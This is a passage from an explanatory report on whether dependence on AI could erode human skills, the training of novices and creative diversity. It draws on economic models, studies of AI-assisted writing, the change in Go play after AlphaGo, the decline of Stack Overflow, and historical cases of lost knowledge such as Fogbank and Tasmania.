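The advantage is gone after three periods, and the automated economy then falls further and further behind. If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, the advantage would last about thirty years. Ide chose these numbers to show how the model works and did not estimate them from data.

Ambitious novices have too little money to prevent this by paying the best experts to take them on, and they cannot easily borrow it because a bank cannot repossess what someone has learned. Instead, they work in exchange for training. Ide's examples include junior investment bankers, some of whom work 100-hour weeks partly for the chance to learn from the best. When AI does the routine work, the novices' labour is worth less to the expert. She has no reason to consider the benefit to everyone her trainees would later have trained, so she may automate more than is good for society.

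Some evidence suggests that working beside experts helps novices learn. Ide cites a study of a large American company whose offices closed and later reopened. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. There is much less evidence that AI is separating novices from the best experts, and most of it is press reports that graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

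AI could also increase the number of trainee positions. If it saved experts enough time, the best ones could take on more projects and more novices, and growth would speed up. New kinds of work that need human beginners would also add positions. Ide thinks the early evidence fits a loss of trainee positions better than either of these possibilities, though he acknowledges that this may be because current AI saves experts only a little time.

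Another objection is that AI may be able to pass on tacit knowledge, which in Ide's model passes only from person to person. The support agents' assistant learned from the conversations of the company's best agents and passed some of their methods on to beginners. If AI can do this in engineering or medicine, novices will have less need to work beside leading experts. But the assistant still needed good agents to learn from. The most skilled agents gained little from it, and the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted suggestions that were worse than their own replies.

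The model also has a threshold at one novice per expert. Below it, there are fewer training places than beginners, so some are never trained and long-run growth stops. AGI could push the ratio close to zero. The economy in Ide's model would then stagnate, because he assumes that only people can be experts. With AGI, output might keep growing while human expertise died out, so the loss would not show up in growth figures.

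## Does AI make human work less original?

A profession that loses technical skill will eventually make mistakes, and some will be obvious, such as a bridge that cracks. A loss of originality can be harder to notice because it may produce no mistakes. If a thousand competent novels are about a lonely lighthouse keeper, someone who reads only one may enjoy it, and the problem becomes visible only when somebody compares them.

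Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) that people disagree about AI and creativity partly because they confuse novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a single work departs from earlier ones, and diversity is how much the works in a collection differ from one another. AI could increase novelty while reducing diversity. It has found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, so it can clearly produce new ideas, but people who rely on it might all end up with the same ones.

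Sameness is often harmless. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that AI models' answers become more alike partly because training makes them more accurate. Engineers, for example, should agree on how much weight a beam can carry. Sameness matters more where there are many good answers, as in fiction, or where the usual answer might be wrong.

### How sameness could spread

Language models tend to give typical answers, so people who ask similar questions start from similar suggestions. In one study that Youngblood and colleagues describe, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Those who worked alone all had different ideas. Of the ideas people developed with ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A user would struggle to notice this overlap, because each person's own ideas can be as varied as before.

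Later work may build on this narrower set of ideas. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article herself. AI-detection software would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. Other people and AI systems may then use the article as a source. Journalists could already copy one another's lists, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

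*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models this process. Ideas lie along a line, with common ones in the middle and rare ones at the ends. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people choose whether to search for an idea themselves, get one from AI with less effort, or do neither. Someone who searches can find any idea, but AI only provides ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes over 40% of what a person might find. The public's view of the subject consists of the 100 most recent finds, and Peterson measures how far it is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

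When AI was no cheaper than searching, the distance was 0.09. A 20% discount on AI raised it to 0.22, and a 50% discount raised it to 0.40.

People in the model have a reason to resist this narrowing, because they earn more for finds that bring the public's view closer to the truth. Rare ideas become more valuable as they get scarcer, and people who are quick to notice this go back to searching for them. The narrowing also stops at the range of ideas AI offers, unless new generations mistake the ideas around them for the full range and search only within it. Peterson calls the narrowing "knowledge collapse", although common ideas survive and only unusual ones disappear.

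The size of the effect depends heavily on how much AI leaves out, and Peterson assumed that amount rather than measuring it. The effect was minimal when he let AI offer ideas up to two standard deviations from the average, a range that excludes well under a tenth of ideas.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable a story was) than stories by people working alone. The least creative writers improved the most, while the most creative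 gained almost nothing.

The stories by writers with access to AI were also more similar to one another. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories by people working alone, so a reader might not notice it in a handful of stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because a writer who uses AI gets a better story, but everyone who reads many such stories gets less variety. But if the most creative writers gain almost nothing from AI, they have less reason to use it, which might preserve some variety.

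The writers in that experiment could not have a conversation with the AI and were not paid to be original. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people converse with the AI and paid some for originality and others for technical quality. In their experiments, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a camera. The AI's complete drafts were very similar to one another, and several stories opened with "I woke up...". People rarely submitted these drafts unchanged, and their editing restored much of the variety. Paying for originality increased variety further in the advertisement experiment, but the increase in the smaller story experiment could have been due to chance.

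People using AI produced less varied work than people writing alone, even when they were paid for originality. Those with more experience of AI tended to rely more on its suggestions, and their work was more alike. This is evidence against the hope that people will become more original as they get used to the tools.

A collection can become less varied even as each work in it seems richer. In another story-writing experiment, reported in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, individual stories combined more genres when AI did more of the creative work, but the writers drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and science fiction.

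In all these experiments a person still controlled the final text. Under near-total dependence, AI might produce most work alone, and that work could be even more alike. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) describes 100 marketing campaigns that AI made without people. All scored 8 out of 10 for quality. They scored about 32 for how much they differed from the average campaign, compared with 54 for campaigns that people made with a standard AI assistant. Researchers have seldom studied the stage in between, where a person contributes to a process that AI mostly runs, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026).

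### When people create without the AI again

If people produce similar work only while using AI, they could make their work varied again by switching it off. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues tested this in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) by asking 460 people to think of unusual uses for objects such as a tyre. In three practice rounds, some people saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding their own ideas, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without help.

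People who had seen strategies later had less original and less varied ideas than those who had never had help. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from either group. In a second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Once the AI was gone, the share of problems solved was 10.6 percentage points lower among people who had received guidance than among those who had worked alone throughout (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6 points).

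This is surprising, because the Turkish pupils whose tutor gave hints did better in their exam than those whose chatbot gave answers. A few minutes may have been too short to learn a new strategy, so people could still have been struggling with it when the test began. Those who saw ready-made ideas also seem to have preferred their own, even though the AI's scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale. If they mostly ignored the AI, the experiment is weak evidence about people who let it do their thinking.

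*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students for longer. Those who used ChatGPT for five days were more creative while they had it, and returned to their original level when they worked without it on days 7 and 30. They apparently lost no individual ability, but their ideas remained unusually similar to one another's. Such a lasting effect from five days of use would be surprising, so a larger study should check it. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer's review of 19 studies also found signs that the similarity persists, but only a few of those studies had tested for it.

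The best-known study of writing with AI, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group of 18 used a language model, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. After the first session, 83% of the language-model group could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. That group also felt the least ownership of their essays and showed weaker connections between brain regions. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session in which they switched conditions, and the brain activity of those who gave up the AI did not fully return to normal.

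A comment by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raises serious doubts about these results. They calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they guarded against false positives. They also described the fourth session's quoting results one way in the results section and the opposite way in the discussion.

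People remember little of a text they did not compose, which is a simpler explanation for the quoting result than mental decline. The search-engine group was as good at quoting as the group without tools, so using a tool did not in itself cause the problem. The study is reasonable evidence that people who let AI write an essay think less about the wording, but weak evidence that this harms their ability to write the next one.

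### Go players after AlphaGo

The strongest evidence that AI can make people more original comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They measured the quality of each move by using KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply.

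Players also began to deviate from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues counted a game's tenth move as its novel move if the first nine moves had appeared in an earlier game but the first ten had not. The novel move tended to come later as the record of past games grew, but after 2016 it came sooner.

The table shows the average quality of moves, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. Quality is measured in percentage points of winning chance, relative to familiar moves played before superhuman AI.

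| | Familiar moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman AI | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman AI | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Novel moves used to weaken a player's position noticeably on average. Afterwards they barely weakened it, and they were better than familiar moves had been before.

The evidence suggests that memorising the program's moves does not fully explain the players' improvement. Their play improved even on the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also improved after move 20, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before.

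However, Shin and colleagues measured novelty, and professional play can become more novel and less diverse at the same time. If every professional adopts the same new opening, their games will differ from past games but resemble one another. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans now find openings repetitive, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices over 37% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because about 40% of all professional moves in the 1950–2021 data matched KataGo's choice, though the two figures may cover different stages of the game.

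Go professionals seem to copy AI mainly in the opening. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) found that their agreement with AI grew much faster for the first 50 moves than for later ones, when AI's play is harder to imitate. According to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), professionals also now sustain more complex positions, in which distant parts of the board affect one another more.

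AI may not be the main reason that openings have become more alike. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study of four centuries of games that attributes only a modest, brief disruption to superhuman AI. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s, then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones.

### What separates Go from prose

Go players' experiments improved their play partly because players could find out whether a strange move worked, both from the program's estimate of their chance of winning and from the result of the game. A novelist who tries a strange first chapter gets a few opinions, which may conflict. But a measure of success as clear as the one in Go can also draw everyone towards the same best move. In online chess, which has an equally clear measure, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players with more experience of AI feedback used a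 less diverse set of openings as a group.

Tournament games also test Go players' unassisted skill, since consulting a program during play is cheating. A player who had only learned to follow KataGo's advice would soon lose. Most writers face no such test. An author can use AI for every chapter, and her publisher may never find out whether she could have written the book alone.

This rule gives players a reason to study AI's moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) explains that professionals used to learn by replaying and discussing the games of other leading players. They now analyse AI's strategies in the same way, and since open-source programs came out in 2017, they have been able to check what AI would do in almost any position.

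People can keep what they learn from a machine after it is gone. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which only one person in 600 discovered a counterintuitive strategy alone. When researchers put three AI players that used the strategy into the first generation of a group, people learned it and passed it on through four generations that had no AI.

Writers could learn from AI by asking it for ten endings to a story and working out why nine are dull. But a writer with a deadline can just use the tenth. Competition between authors, and some readers' preference for human work, might reward authors who do more than that, but someone writing a product description has little reason to make it different from everyone else's.

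### Books, images and music

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is mostly consistent with the laboratory results. In studies of real work, such as published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, the review Dolan describes found a small reduction in variety.

Youngblood and colleagues report that the share of new books written with AI's help rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than half in 2025. The number of new releases on Amazon roughly tripled. Average quality fell, but the number of fairly good books rose, and the value readers got beyond what they paid increased by an estimated 7%. That estimate measures the benefit to readers, who can gain even as books grow more alike. Plots written by language models repeat one another far more than plots written by people, but this does not show how similar the books are after authors edit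 them.

People can cause some of the sameness themselves. A study of 130,882 chains of remixes on Artbreeder, a website where users remix one another's AI-generated images, found that the chains drifted towards a few common themes. People tended to choose simple, familiar images as their starting points, although remixes of unusual images proved more popular.

Whether AI makes music less original is still largely an open question, because the review included too few studies of music. In the AI Song Contest, nearly every team had AI generate separate parts of a song, and the team members then combined the parts themselves. That leaves people plenty of room for originality, but contest teams care more about the result than someone who needs background music for an advertisement does.

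### Are newer models more varied?

Most of the experiments used models that are now old, but newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same creative prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models, where a lower number means more similar answers. For prompts about unusual uses of everyday objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For a broader set of real users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

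The first decline is large, but each model answered each prompt only once, and its whole list of uses counted as a single answer. Some of the similarity could therefore come from how models now write lists. The study also left out users, who can ask for something stranger or rewrite what they get. Still, its results make it less likely that people could stay original just by using different companies' models.

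Developers can make AI output more varied. Adding randomness alone works badly because it can produce nonsense. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested a technique that steers a model away from the answers it would normally give, which increased the variety of its output by 85–167%. Of the 16 regular AI users who tried it, 11 said they would use the strongest version for several kinds of task, compared with 3 for ordinary AI. The sample is too small to predict what millions would choose, but it suggests that companies could offer more variety without driving users away.

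## Could lost knowledge be rebuilt?

Fading skills, untrained beginners and a narrower range of ideas would matter much less if people could reverse them within a few years. The argument for catastrophe depends on recovery being impossible or too slow to help. Two groups of researchers have built mathematical models in which a society that relies on AI loses knowledge and may never get it back. There are also a few historical cases in which people lost a technique, and at least one in which they recovered it.

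### How good advice could drain shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a society whose shared knowledge shrinks because AI gives everyone good advice. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease behaves, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, because she can't interpret the symptoms without understanding the disease.

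People working on a particular problem often also learn something that others can use. A doctor who works hard on a puzzling case helps her patient and learns a little about the disease that may reach other doctors. Her own reward comes almost entirely from helping the patient. Economists call the benefit to other doctors an externality, an effect on others that she has no personal reason to consider.

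If AI can tell a doctor what is wrong with a patient, she has less reason to work it out herself. Relying on the AI is sensible, and the patient may be better off. But the doctor no longer learns anything about the disease that she could pass on, so later doctors inherit less knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "knowledge collapse" for a long-run state in which general knowledge has disappeared. Peterson used the same term for something milder, in which common ideas survive.

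### A worked example

In the model, a community keeps trying to estimate something that changes over time. Its general knowledge, X, measures how precise the estimate is. (X is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a larger X means smaller errors.) From one period to the next, X follows this rule:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

Here E is the total effort people put into learning, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Learning raises X, and then changes in the world make some of what people know outdated.

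Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and λE stays at 10. X settles near 6.2, where new learning exactly replaces what goes out of date. The table shows what happens if everyone then stops making an effort. Its last column gives the chance that the community's estimate is close enough to the truth to be useful (within one unit, in the model).

| Periods without effort | Knowledge (X) | Chance that the estimate is close enough |
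|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 99% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the table, effort stops all at once. In the full model, people choose how much effort to put in, and they put in less as X falls. A doctor who barely understands a disease gains little from studying a patient's symptoms closely, so she studies them less, and the doctors after her know even less.

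Whether this spiral takes X to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. Suppose X is already close to zero and then halves. The reward for effort falls by about 29%, but holding X steady now takes only a quarter as much effort. If people cut their effort by 2% for each 1% fall in the reward, effort halves, which is still more than the quarter needed, so knowledge grows again. If they cut it by 6%, effort falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking. The threshold is 4%, where effort falls to the quarter needed to hold X steady.

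Below that line, very accurate AI can still push knowledge down to a low level, but knowledge would recover if people stopped using the AI. Above it, recovery is not guaranteed, because knowledge that falls below a tipping point keeps falling to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge falls to zero however much society had at the start. Switching the AI off would then restore knowledge only if people still knew enough to find learning worthwhile.

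A response of 4% is very strong, because a 10% smaller reward would then cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the real figure. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) considers it the model's most important unknown and expects it to vary between fields. Doctors and engineers might not cut back much, because they also study to keep their licences and reputations and to avoid being sued, but people whose learning nobody monitors might cut back a lot.

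### A trap of motivation

Knowledge is easy to rebuild in this model once people want to. In the worked example, X had fallen to 0.9 after ten idle periods. If λE then returned to 10, X would rise to 5.2 in one period and 6.0 in the next. A society stays in the trap because nobody has enough reason to make the effort. A government could get it out by paying people to learn.

The model's estimate of recovery is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out teachers. In the model, an hour of study adds the same amount to general knowledge however much people already know. Real engineering students would learn much more slowly if nobody could explain the textbook.

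The model also assumes that everything earlier generations learned stays available in records, and that knowledge shrinks only because the world changes. This describes software or infectious diseases better than bridges, since steel behaves as it did a century ago. If the world changed a hundred times more slowly than in the example, ten idle periods would lower X only from 6.2 to 5.8. So the model does not show that a society would lose structural engineering in this way, though engineers could still forget it.

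### Knowledge from AI, and from grandmothers

In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption was already doubtful when the paper came out in February 2026. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, whose predictions biologists everywhere can use. Later that year AI proved long-standing conjectures, so the assumption is plainly false for mathematics.

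Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension that adds AI's own discoveries to people's contribution, λE, so knowledge no longer falls to zero. In the worked example, if people contributed nothing and AI contributed 1 per period (a tenth of what people used to add), X would settle at about 2.7. The estimate would still be close enough 90% of the time. If AI contributed 10, it would fully replace people's contribution.

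They expect this to work best where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. AI may add less where checking is slow. An engineer who wants to know how a new kind of concrete ages has to wait for it to age, or trust a simulation.

AI's discoveries weaken the prediction that society's knowledge will disappear, but they don't make people less dependent on AI. X measures the knowledge available to everyone, whether or not anybody understands it. With AI contributing 10 per period, the community could make excellent estimates for centuries without anyone being able to explain them. If the AI then stopped, people would have records that they had never learned to use.

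The basic model also assumes that everyone in a generation is identical and lives for only one period. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out older experts. She draws on anthropological research on grandmothers, who can no longer have children but spend much of their effort helping younger relatives survive. Senior doctors and engineers may likewise teach because they care about their students or their profession, and AI that diagnoses patients does not take away that motive.

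Mathematically, such teachers have the same effect as AI's discoveries. If they added 1 per period regardless of what everyone else did, X would again settle at about 2.7 instead of zero. But if newcomers stopped becoming experts, no one would replace the last generation of these teachers.

### The programmers who stopped asking in public

Acemoglu and colleagues' main real-world example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. A programmer who fixes a rare fault gets her own system working again, but writing up the solution mostly helps strangers.

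Few people ask questions on Stack Overflow now. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) compares that month's total with the 207,204 questions people posted in March 2014. The yearly totals fell from about 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and then to 109,000 in 2025.

The number of questions peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg (2026) notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. Many newcomers found the site hostile. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative scores. But the yearly total fell by 39% in the six years before 2023 and by 92% in the next three, which is hard to explain without AI. Kallel and El Louadi also cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release,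 compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

Programmers now ask fewer questions in public, but they may be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents, which Kallel and El Louadi call relocation. The knowledge may therefore still exist, but it could be harder to recover. Anyone can read the roughly 24 million questions in Stack Overflow's archive, but its newest entries increasingly describe old tools. The newer solutions may exist only in chat logs that belong to AI companies.

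Kallel and El Louadi suggest a test of the whole theory. If AI depends on knowledge that people have stopped producing, its advice should eventually get worse in the fields where they stopped first. So far the opposite has happened in programming, where coding agents improved enormously while people mostly stopped posting on Stack Overflow. One reason may be that an AI can run its code to see whether it works, so it needs fewer human answers. The decline could still come later, but the burden of proof is now on those who expect it.

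### When learning requires skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, locate the danger elsewhere. In their model, people who have lost a skill also learn more slowly, because they have little to build on. Two equations describe how human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, change over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

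Capability runs from 0 to 1. The first half of the first equation represents learning, which needs both existing skill (H) and practice (1 − D), and slows near mastery. The small number ε, normally 0.01, represents what education can do for people who have no skill left. The equation's second half represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

In the second equation, K is the AI's capability and D̄ is the average level of delegation. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The parameters α, β, γ and δ set how fast people learn, forget, respond to better AI and copy one another.

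As long as K is below 1, society can settle in a state where people do everything themselves and are fully capable, or in one where they delegate everything and can do nothing. Park and colleagues ran many simulations of 100 people to see which state they approached. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They conclude that beyond a critical threshold near 0.85, a slightly better AI causes human skill to collapse.

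That number deserves little weight because the threshold seems to depend on how skilled people are when the AI arrives. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.80, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. When Park and colleagues start the equations at 0.95 with almost no delegation, capability stays near its maximum for every K below 1.

The link to real data is weak too. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for each of four fields from a single result, such as the Turkish pupils' exam scores or the Polish doctors' detection rates. Adjusting one number can always match one result, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the model, and they acknowledge that this method has "zero degrees of freedom". The model also treats the pupils' scores as a loss, although the pupils had learned less than their classmates rather than forgotten anything.

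A larger test used 102 average scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fit the scores closely, but it used internet access as a proxy for delegation, and schools changed in many other ways during those years. Park and colleagues accept that the test can't establish a cause.

To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI's scores on professional exams and similar tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 two years later. If the threshold were real and this method measured K correctly, society would have crossed it more than three years ago. The collapse may take longer than that, or exam scores may overstate what AI can do at work. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

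Park and colleagues' equations do not support their most alarming claim, that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They say people who had lost all capability and then gave up AI completely would take about 2,000 units of time to regain half of it, but elsewhere in the paper they give between 28 and 78 units for recovery. With their usual settings, the first equation gives about 92. To get 2,000, they seem to have assumed that people would keep learning as slowly as they did at the start, whereas in the equation each bit of regained skill makes the next easier to learn. Losing the skill is no faster, since people who delegate everything take about 150 units to fall from full capability to 1% of it.

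Cutting ε tenfold, to 0.001, would lengthen the recovery only to about 138 units. But if ε were exactly zero, people who had lost everything would never recover. In practice, recovery would therefore depend on having something left to learn from, such as a few teachers, good records or working examples.

In both models, the loss lasts mainly because people have no reason to practise while AI does the work better. The models are much less informative about whether people could recover a skill if they badly needed it. Historical cases help answer that question.

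### A material nobody could make

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, an American nuclear warhead carried by submarines. The United States stopped making it around 1990 and decided in 2000 to start again to refurbish old warheads. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. Workers had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

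The agency reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new factory, but the material it made did not work properly. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the new Fogbank was too pure. The old process had left an impurity that the warhead needed, so engineers had to change the new process to put it back.

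This case shows why records may not be enough. The original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered, and if so, they would have had no reason to write it down. The audit also mentions an internal report on an earlier warhead that warned that having made something before does not guarantee being able to make it again.

But the engineers succeeded, and production was ready in 2008. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency later said the new material was as good as the original or better. The problems delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and added $69 million to the cost. Only $22 million of that went on fixing Fogbank, while $23 million went on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

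The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit shows terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. The new factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and the agency put off work on a substitute until Fogbank had already failed. Better managers would probably have recovered the material sooner. But the audit also states that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank.

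Fogbank fits the motivational trap well, since people stopped making it when no more was needed and relearned how when demand returned. Recovering the process after about a decade of disuse took eight years, including delays, which counts against the claim that a decade of disuse takes centuries to undo. However, the agency had advantages that a near-totally dependent society would lack. It had lost one technique from a science that many people still understood, it could hire trained chemists and engineers, and old warheads still contained the original material.

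Lost knowledge can sometimes be recovered because people who have it are still alive. Before the year 2000, companies had to repair old software that might fail because it stored years as two digits. According to MSDN Magazine (2016), ageing programmers came out of retirement to work on billions of lines of mostly forgotten code. The repairs would have been much harder thirty years later, when most of these programmers would have died.

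Better records help. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that workers at Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made nuclear weapon cores, documented every process in detail, and that today's staff use those records to make better decisions. But these staff are already weapons experts, so the example does not show that a beginner could learn to make a core from the same records.

### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

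Tasmania might be a case of much deeper loss. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that over about 8,000 years before Europeans arrived, Tasmanians lost valuable technologies including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs.

Henrich argues that the population was too small and isolated. Most people who copy an expert toolmaker do slightly worse than the expert, and only a few do better. A large population usually has someone who improves on the best earlier work, but a small one may not. On this account, a small population's tools slowly get worse, and it can lose skills that its members are still trying to learn.

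Archaeologists dispute whether Tasmanian technology declined overall. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which found that Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. It also reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. The planes improved over successive generations of participants when each person saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or four.

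*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes other critics who point to small populations that have kept very complex technologies. But Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested Henrich's mathematics under more cautious assumptions and found that it mostly held up. Henrich's mechanism is therefore possible, but this result does not settle what happened in Tasmania.

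Even if Henrich is right, the comparison with AI is loose, because the Tasmanians had no writing and their losses took thousands of years. His argument is most useful as a warning about having too few learners. If only a handful of people still learned a profession because AI did the work, each new group might be slightly worse than the last, however hard they tried. Isolation would matter too, since a world that depended on a single AI would have no other society to relearn from.

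### Would AI's own records and lessons help?

Unlike Fogbank's engineers, a future society would have a detailed record of how AI had done the work. Chemists in the 1980s did many things they never wrote down, but the operators of an AI-run factory could store every instruction and measurement, possibly including the level of an impurity that nobody thought important. Rebuilders would still have to find that one measurement among billions.

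A record for rebuilding lost knowledge would need to be more than a collection of raw logs. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) proposes a lasting store of explicit knowledge that does not belong to any single AI system. It would keep each claim with its evidence, its known exceptions and the conditions under which it holds. The store is meant to help AI systems learn from one another, but people could benefit too if they could read the entries. It would be less useful for preserving tacit knowledge, such as how a material feels when it is about to crack.

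AI might also give people less reason to look at the record. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that when AI makes knowledge easy to get, people have less incentive to retrace the steps that produced it. Someone would need those steps to rebuild the knowledge or to notice that it was wrong.

How much AI could help people relearn a lost skill depends on why they need it back. If they have changed their minds about relying on AI and it still works, it could teach them while continuing to do the work. Recovery might then take about as long as ordinary professional training. Nobody has tried this with a whole profession, but there is no obvious reason it would be impossible.

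If people no longer trust the AI, they can't fully trust its lessons either. Mathematicians would be in the best position, because a simple program can check each step of a formal proof, no matter who wrote it. Chemists could repeat experiments, and bridge engineers could test small models, though some faults in bridges appear only after decades of traffic.

Having more than one AI to learn from would also help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a different model to study AI that pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. In that model, replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. Independent systems would also let learners compare answers.

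The hardest case is a sudden, lasting failure of AI. People would need records they could read without it, and enough time to train. Suppose a country needs 20,000 structural engineers and has 100 left. If every engineer could train five others every six years, there would be 600 after six years, 3,600 after twelve and 21,600 after eighteen. Recovery would be slow and dangerous, but the loss would not be permanent. If all 100 had already died, the first students would have to teach themselves from the records, and some of their bridges might fail for reasons the records didn't cover.

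## Can human ability be kept on purpose?

A society that still has some experts can rebuild a profession much more easily than one that has only books, so it matters a lot whether anyone keeps practising skills that no longer pay. Some people do this for fun, and employers or governments could require others to do it.

### Why chess thrived and a decompilation site closed

Computers have played chess better than people for about two decades, and the game is booming. Chess.com's membership grew from 100 million in December 2022 to 250 million in early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). That total presumably includes many people who signed up and never came back, but *Who Benefits from AI?* reports that people also play more than 90 million games a month on Lichess, a free rival.

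AI even helps people practise. After a game on Lichess, a player can ask Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person, to analyse her moves, though asking it during the game would be cheating. In 2020, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* reported that Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for using chess programs, and that it had caught 42 grandmasters cheating over the years.

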